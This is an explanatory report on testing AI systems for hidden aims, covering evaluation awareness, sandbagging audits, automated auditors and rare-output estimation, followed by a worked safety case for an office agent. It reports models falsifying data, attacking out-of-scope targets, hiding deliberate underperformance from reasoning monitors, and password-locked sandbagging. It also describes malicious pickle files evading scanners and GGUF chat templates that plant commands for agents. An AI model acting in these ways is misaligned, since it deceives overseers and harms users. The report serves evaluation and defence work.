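### How awareness changes behaviour

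In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of how models behave when they have a reason to deceive. In one scenario, the model learns that a high score on a knowledge test will lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. In another, it must record values above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to falsify them. OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote that the scenario looked like a test of alignment, and this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved.

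Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied where such remarks come from. The share of samples that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during a part of o3's training that aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment scenarios. They suggest that reasoning about how a task will be graded helps a model score well on many kinds of task, so training may keep producing such reasoning.

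A model that recognises a test can behave worse in it than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of how six models respond to warnings, such as a message denying access. The models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use of OpenAI's coding tool. When their reasoning correctly identified what the test measured, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but the study shows that testers can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is worse.

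Recent system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, show how much this weakens test results. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests on a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's scenarios, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and the model could have been aware of evaluation in more samples without mentioning it. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that, for a similar reason, declined to give any assessment of another leading model's alignment.

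Bad results can be just as hard to interpret. When the AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. However, the institute notes that in earlier real incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of the environment as simulated before going out of scope. Even a model that attacks only targets it believes are fake can therefore do real harm by mistake.

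Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it didn't always put into words. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts contained signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because a reader needs both to correct the audit's results.

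Making tests more like real use can reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from a point in the original conversation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The relative difference was about the same after OpenAI excluded cases where either model mentioned a test. The replay wasn't completely convincing, though. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

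Researchers with access to the weights can also weaken the model's internal signal of awareness that it is being tested, then repeat the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour, which is direct evidence that awareness of the test was affecting the results.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so testers can look there for an aim that doesn't show in the answer. Developers still find this useful. Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model does next, and OpenAI finds that monitors with access to the reasoning generally catch more than those that see only actions.

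But OpenAI also reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When it also told them to hide this, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. This shows that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to, but not that it would do so without being told. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the next version is even better at evading such monitors in some tests.

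Training can also remove the evidence of misbehavior while leaving its cause in place. Between an earlier training stage and release, o3's rate of falsifying the log fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing about the grader.

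### Auditing games with human teams

Methods for finding hidden aims need test cases where someone knows the right answer. An auditing game provides such cases. One team trains a behaviour into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is.

The AI Security Institute ran such a game with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a research organisation (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two imitated a much weaker model on some tasks unless the input contained a secret password, which let the red team prove the ability was still there. The other three were harmless, but two of these had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. A blue team of similar size received the weights and had to say how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

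In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes to detect deception. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

| Model | What the red team did | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
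| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for use. Cedar's wrong answers looked like honest mistakes because they closely resembled those of the weaker model.

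Training worked better than the other methods. Training on a single correct example of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, where later analysis showed that it worked. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement doesn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training mainly for removing sandbagging before developers measure what a model can do. With so few models and a single blue team, the game can't give a reliable detection rate.

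### Automated auditors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the blue team with an AI agent to run many more audits. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and then trained the models not to confess. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

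The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% by using another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed the target's activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Audits using the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when the model had been trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when the researchers had used example conversations and the stronger training against confessing. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model, the human team's most common mistake.

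*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a different tool, which briefly retrains a limited number of the model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled experiments, this revealed hidden behaviours even though the auditor didn't know what triggered them. No one yet knows how it compares with other auditing methods.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

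A hidden aim might affect only one input in a billion. An event that rare would have a 63% chance of happening at least once in a billion uses, but testers would almost never see it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the task as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], where x is drawn from D.

D is a distribution of inputs, M(x) is the model's output, and C is a formal rule that gives 1 for the unwanted output and 0 for any other. Ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero, whether the true probability of the unwanted output was 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton studied the simplest case, in which the unwanted output is one particular next token.

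A model computes a score for every possible next token, so the scores can show when an unwanted token came close to being chosen. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses these scores to divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, if one input in ten reaches the first score level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for nine levels, the final event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, but no step requires estimating a probability below one in ten.

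The paper also proposes a way to score such methods, under which a method gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. This matters because auditors can miss a real failure if the estimate is too low and waste time if it is too high.

These methods produce estimates, not guaranteed upper bounds. If the trigger is a secret phrase and similar phrases don't raise the token's score, the levels don't help find it. A hidden aim would also usually appear in a series of actions, and nobody has a formal rule C that recognises one.

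### How much such evidence shows

A proof that a model has no hidden aim would need a formal definition of an aim and an argument that covers every input. Probes and audits provide neither. Compact proofs, which use an explanation of how a network works, have so far succeeded only on very small networks.

It is also unclear how well results from planted aims apply to aims that arise by accident in ordinary training. Planted aims may be easier to find, because narrow training can leave traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which simple tools recovered some of the material used to plant a behaviour. Taylor and colleagues add that training may restore a password-locked model's abilities more easily than those of a model that sandbags for its own reasons. But planted aims may also be harder to find, because a red team can train a model to sandbag without reasoning about it, while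 an accidental sandbagger might have to write out its plan. A high success rate on planted aims is therefore weak evidence that auditors would find a natural one. Failure to find planted aims is more informative, because auditors who miss simple planted behaviours have little basis for saying a model has no subtler ones.

The strongest argument for relying on this evidence is that several methods may agree. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and tests it with three methods. Each method misses such an aim half the time but never gives a false positive. If their misses are independent, three clean results reduce the chance to about 1.4%. If all three miss the same aims, the chance falls only to 5.3%, the same as after one clean result.

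The experiments give some support to both assumptions. In AuditBench, an agent found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits when it had reports from Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with the target, and in 17 when it had ordinary chat. It found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 37 audits with Petri's reports and 60 with chat, so the two approaches missed different things. But in the sandbagging game, the red team's odd habits caused both the people who read transcripts and the probes for deception to make errors. Before counting agreement between methods as evidence, a developer should therefore test them on models with known hidden aims to see whether they fail on the same models.

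## A worked example: sorting the safety claims of one AI agent

Most developers have several safety claims to support, and a search for hidden aims helps with only one of them. Suppose a company builds an office agent on a language model downloaded from Hugging Face. The agent reads and sends mail, writes and runs code, and uses a small image classifier to sort scanned attachments. The company has trained the model further on its customer records. It lets customers chat with the agent, and it plans to publish the new weights.

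The company wants to make eight claims. The second column shows which of the five sorting questions decides the method for each.

| Claim | Deciding question | Method | Evidence required | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never connects to an address off an approved list | Does the system's state show a violation? Yes, a connection is a recorded action | Proof about the surrounding software, network reachability analysis | A checked proof, the firewall rules, a red team's search for other routes | All traffic passes through the checked code, and no approved machine forwards data |
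| Mail content can't choose recipients | Does the state show a violation? Yes, if the software labels where each value came from | Information-flow control | A proof that only trusted values reach the recipient field | The labels are right, and users don't paste in an attacker's address |
| Loading the weights runs no code | Can the company write down everything the adversary may do? Yes, if the file format has no instructions | A data-only format | A format check of every weight file, a review of the loader | The loader has no exploitable flaw |
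| Small changes to a scan don't change its label | Is a proof feasible at this size? Yes, for a small network | Neural network verifier | A certificate for each picture that also allows for rounding | The attacker stays within the size limit |
| The model reveals only a bounded amount about any customer record | Can the adversary reach the assumptions? No, if nobody can predict the training noise | Differential privacy | ε and δ, a proof for the training procedure actually used, an audit | No customer's data appears in more records than the proof allows |
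| Determined users can't extract dangerous instructions | Does the state show a violation? No, someone has to interpret the text | Search for attacks | Attempts, hours and successes of adaptive attackers | Later attackers are no better than the testers |
| The model has no hidden aim | Does the state show a violation? No, and the model may recognise the test | Audits with several methods | Detection rates on models with planted aims | Natural aims are no harder to find than planted ones |
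| The safeguards survive release of the weights | Can anyone change the system after the check? Yes, anyone who downloads it | Retraining attacks on a stated budget | The data, computing power and hours needed to remove the safeguards | Attackers have no larger budget |

The company can't establish the claims about dangerous instructions, hidden aims and released weights as they are worded. It can only report how hard people tried to refute them and what those people found. The claim about customer records covers only the company's own training, because the company doesn't control what the original developer did with other people's data.

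The company should settle the loading claim first, because malicious code in a model file would run before the agent starts and could switch off the software that checks connections and recipients.

### Files that can contain code

Many developers share model weights as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that one instruction can fetch a Python function by name and another can call it. Legitimate model files use both to rebuild complicated objects. An attacker can use them to fetch and call the function that runs operating-system commands, so the victim's computer runs the attacker's command while loading the model.

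*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The 44.9% includes older repositories, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a decline.

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded models. Most scanners check the functions that a file imports against a list of dangerous or safe ones, so an attacker who knows the list can look for a function that does the same job as a dangerous one but passes the check. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, found 133 functions in Python libraries that attackers could use, and 89% of them got past the best of the four scanners tested.

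The scanners improved, and by July 2026 six out of eight caught a sample of that attack, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). But the paper's own new attack had a 63% evasion rate across ten scanners. Qin and colleagues then found another blind spot and built DITTO, a scanner that traces what a file would do without running its dangerous steps. DITTO caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. In a separate test, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models.

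DITTO's result is impressive, but it comes from a fixed set of 92 attacks. Even if future attacks were drawn at random from the same source, the 95% upper bound on the share it misses would be 3.2%. That bound doesn't apply to attackers who have read the paper, because they won't choose their attacks at random.

Other formats that can contain code have similar problems. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two test attacks, in a format called Skops, that one of Hugging Face's scanners did not flag.

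No scanner can always tell which pickle files are harmful. A pickle file can run any Python program, so such a scanner would solve the halting problem. A tool can still be sound if it rejects every file that uses a function not known to be safe. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, has a restricted loader that does this. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories contained a model this loader couldn't load, and that some libraries switch it off for that reason. Their own tool creates a separate list of permitted functions for each library. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones.

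Even when the list of safe functions is short, their safety is an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Pradhan and colleagues say their attack is the first to get past PyTorch's restricted loader.

### A format with no instructions

The alternative is a format that has no way to call a function. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, consists of a header followed by raw numbers. For each tensor (an array of numbers), the header gives the type, the shape, and the positions s and e where its data starts and ends. If there are k tensors and L bytes of data, a valid file must satisfy

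s₁ = 0, eᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ for every i < k, and e_k = L.

The length of each tensor's data, eᵢ − sᵢ, must also equal its number of entries times the bytes per entry. Suppose a file contains a 2-by-3 tensor and a tensor with five entries, at four bytes per entry. The first takes up 24 bytes and the second 20, for a total of 44, so the loader must reject the file if it has 45 bytes of data.

With safetensors, an engineer can examine one loader to work out whether any file could make it do more than read numbers, whereas with pickle someone has to judge every new file. PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code. This is true of the format, but a flaw in the loader could still allow a file to run code in practice.

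Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) spent two person-weeks reviewing the loader for the security company Trail of Bits. In *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, they reported no high-severity flaws and three of medium severity. One of the three was that the loader didn't check that e_k = L, so an attacker could append data to a file and make two programs read it as different models. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the loader now refuses such files.

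Dahlgren and colleagues also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could run an attacker's code. The company should therefore download a safetensors version or convert the file on an isolated machine. Hugging Face reports in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) that safetensors is now the default format on its site, so the company can usually find a version to download.

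The audit supports the claim about the loader but doesn't prove it. A machine-checked proof looks feasible for a format this simple, whereas a perfect pickle scanner is impossible.

### The files next to the weights

A downloaded model also comes with a configuration file. From August 2025 to March 2026, one field in that file could make Hugging Face's transformers library download and run an attacker's code. Pluto Security, which discovered the flaw, reports in *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* that this worked even when the user had forbidden remote code. The company says the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x if the user had also installed a package called kernels, but the public vulnerability record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected.

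For about six months, loading a model could run code even if its weights were stored as safetensors and loading the weights alone ran none.

Another Hugging Face library, diffusers, checked the configuration file in one request and loaded the model in another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reports that an attacker could change the file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the two requests. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code.

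A model file can also do harm even if loading it runs no code. GGUF, another data-only format, includes a chat template, which assembles the text that the model reads. Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories in November 2026 and reported five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads. Nobody else appears to have confirmed the count. In some of these models, the template included an instruction to start every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would start a Windows program hidden in the file after the last tensor. In others, a trigger phrase caused the template to insert an instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

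The template could only add text, so loading the file was harmless. But the office agent runs code and might follow the order. Safetensors models come with the same kind of template in a separate file, so the company can't rely on the loading claim here. It needs the approved list of addresses to block the download.

### Combining the evidence

Suppose an attacker who works on the agent for a week has an 86% chance of getting the model to follow their instructions. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the proof about connections depends on a false assumption that the attacker can exploit. (Both numbers are hypothetical.) To send customer files to an unapproved address, the attacker needs the model to try it and the boundary to fail. The probability of both can't be higher than the smaller of the two:

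Pr[the model fails and the boundary fails] ≤ min(0.86, 0.01) = 0.01.

If the two failures are independent, the probability of both is 0.86 × 0.01, or 0.86%. The claim about connections therefore has about a 1% risk of failing, however easily the model is manipulated. The claim about dangerous instructions has the full 86% risk, because the harm is in the text and the boundary doesn't check what the text means. A single risk figure for the whole agent would be badly wrong for at least one of the claims.

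The assumption is either true or false, and the 1% expresses how unsure the company is about it. It isn't a failure rate that anyone can measure by counting. If a thousand customers run identical copies of the agent, there will probably be no break-ins, rather than about ten. But if the assumption is false, an attacker who finds the route can use it against all thousand.

If layers share a weakness, adding them reduces risk less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Suppose the agent's connection check and a firewall on the same machine each have a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. But if half of each layer's risk comes from malicious code in the model file that disables both, that chance is about 0.5%, or fifty times as high. A firewall on a separate machine would avoid this weakness.

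Model scanners show how serious such overlap can be. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways common machine learning libraries load pickle data. All four scanners missed the same 19, so running all four would have given no more protection against those 19 than running one.

Failures of the model and the boundary may also be correlated, because an attacker skilled enough to take control of the model may be better than average at getting around the boundary. In the example, this correlation can raise the risk from 0.86% to at most 1%.

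### Recording the choices in a safety case

Nuclear, aviation and railway companies have long used structured arguments called safety cases. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an evidence-based argument for why the risk from a system is acceptable. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* adds that the argument should be clear and assessable, and that it applies to a given context. A safety case for the office agent therefore wouldn't cover the same model with different tools.

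For the downloaded model, the top claim might be "loading this model runs no code from its publisher that can act on the computer". It depends on four smaller claims:

- Every weight file is in safetensors format. The evidence is a format check of each file.
- The loader only reads numbers from these files. The evidence is the 2023 audit and a review of every change since then.
- No other file can make the library fetch or run code. The evidence is a review of the configuration and template, a list of library versions without known flaws, and a trial run on a machine with no network connection.
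- The agent loads exactly the files that the company checked. The evidence is a comparison of digital fingerprints at every start.

Writing the argument down lets a reviewer look for missing steps as well as weak evidence. If the company had written this case in October 2025 without the claim about other files, the top claim could have been false even if every smaller claim was true.

The AI Security Institute's guidance consists mostly of templates and sketches. Its list of publications, *Safety Cases*, includes a sketch for AI control (safeguards meant to work even if the model tries to get around them), which would help the company with the claim about connections. A sketch based on debate would help with the claim about hidden aims, and an example for safeguards against misuse would help with the claim about dangerous instructions. The institute presents the sketches as possible building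 blocks, to be ready well before anyone can write full safety cases, and its programme includes red teaming them. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues see safety cases as a way for developers to carry out the plans in their safety frameworks (*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*).

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) questions how AI researchers have adapted the idea. It draws on experience in safety-critical industries to argue for rethinking the foundations of these cases.

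In September 2026 OpenAI proposed extending the practice to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

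The proposal would give several senior managers a veto over each run, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically. The automatic pause is the stronger measure because it doesn't depend on a manager deciding to stop valuable work. The reviewers named in the report, such as the heads of research and safety, all work for the developer.

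If the company trains its office agent by letting it run code, the claim about connections has to hold during training too. The company should therefore state in the safety case which proofs also cover the training machines.

### Changes that reopen a claim

A safety case applies to the system as it was when someone checked it. The company should list in advance which changes make each claim uncertain again:

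| Change | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
| New language model weights | Loading, customer records, dangerous instructions, hidden aims, released weights |
| New image classifier | Loading, stability to small changes |
| New tool, such as a web browser | Connections, recipients, dangerous instructions, hidden aims |
| New access, such as another mailbox or an extra approved address | Connections, recipients, hidden aims |
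| New library version or hardware | Connections, recipients, loading, stability to small changes |
| New published attack | Every claim whose evidence or assumptions it affects |

The proofs of the claims about connections and recipients hold for any output from the language model, so they don't need to be redone when the model's weights change. This saves a lot of work for a company that updates its model every month.

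OpenAI has had to revisit its own safety claims. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring, and restored limited access. In August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities. It then required its strictest security for work involving them and kept many jobs paused until those jobs met the requirement.

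Some developers also review their evidence on a schedule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The second rule matters more for an agent like this one, because someone can add a tool in an afternoon and the outdated claim could otherwise stand for months until the next scheduled review.

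### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does each claim name the exact weights, software versions and settings that it covers?
2. Does the evidence cover every file that the agent loads, including configuration files and chat templates?
3. If the company has replaced a claim about content with one about actions, does the case say what the new claim leaves out?
4. Which assumptions behind each proof could an opponent make false, and who has tried?
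5. Did the testers know how the defence worked, how long did they have, and could they break the agent without it?
6. Which pieces of evidence would fail together if one shared component, such as the loader, turned out to be malicious?
7. Which probabilities come from measurements, and which are someone's judgement?
8. Who will notice a new tool, new weights or new access, and does the agent stop until someone has checked the affected claims again?
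9. Who can refuse approval, and does at least one of them work outside the company?
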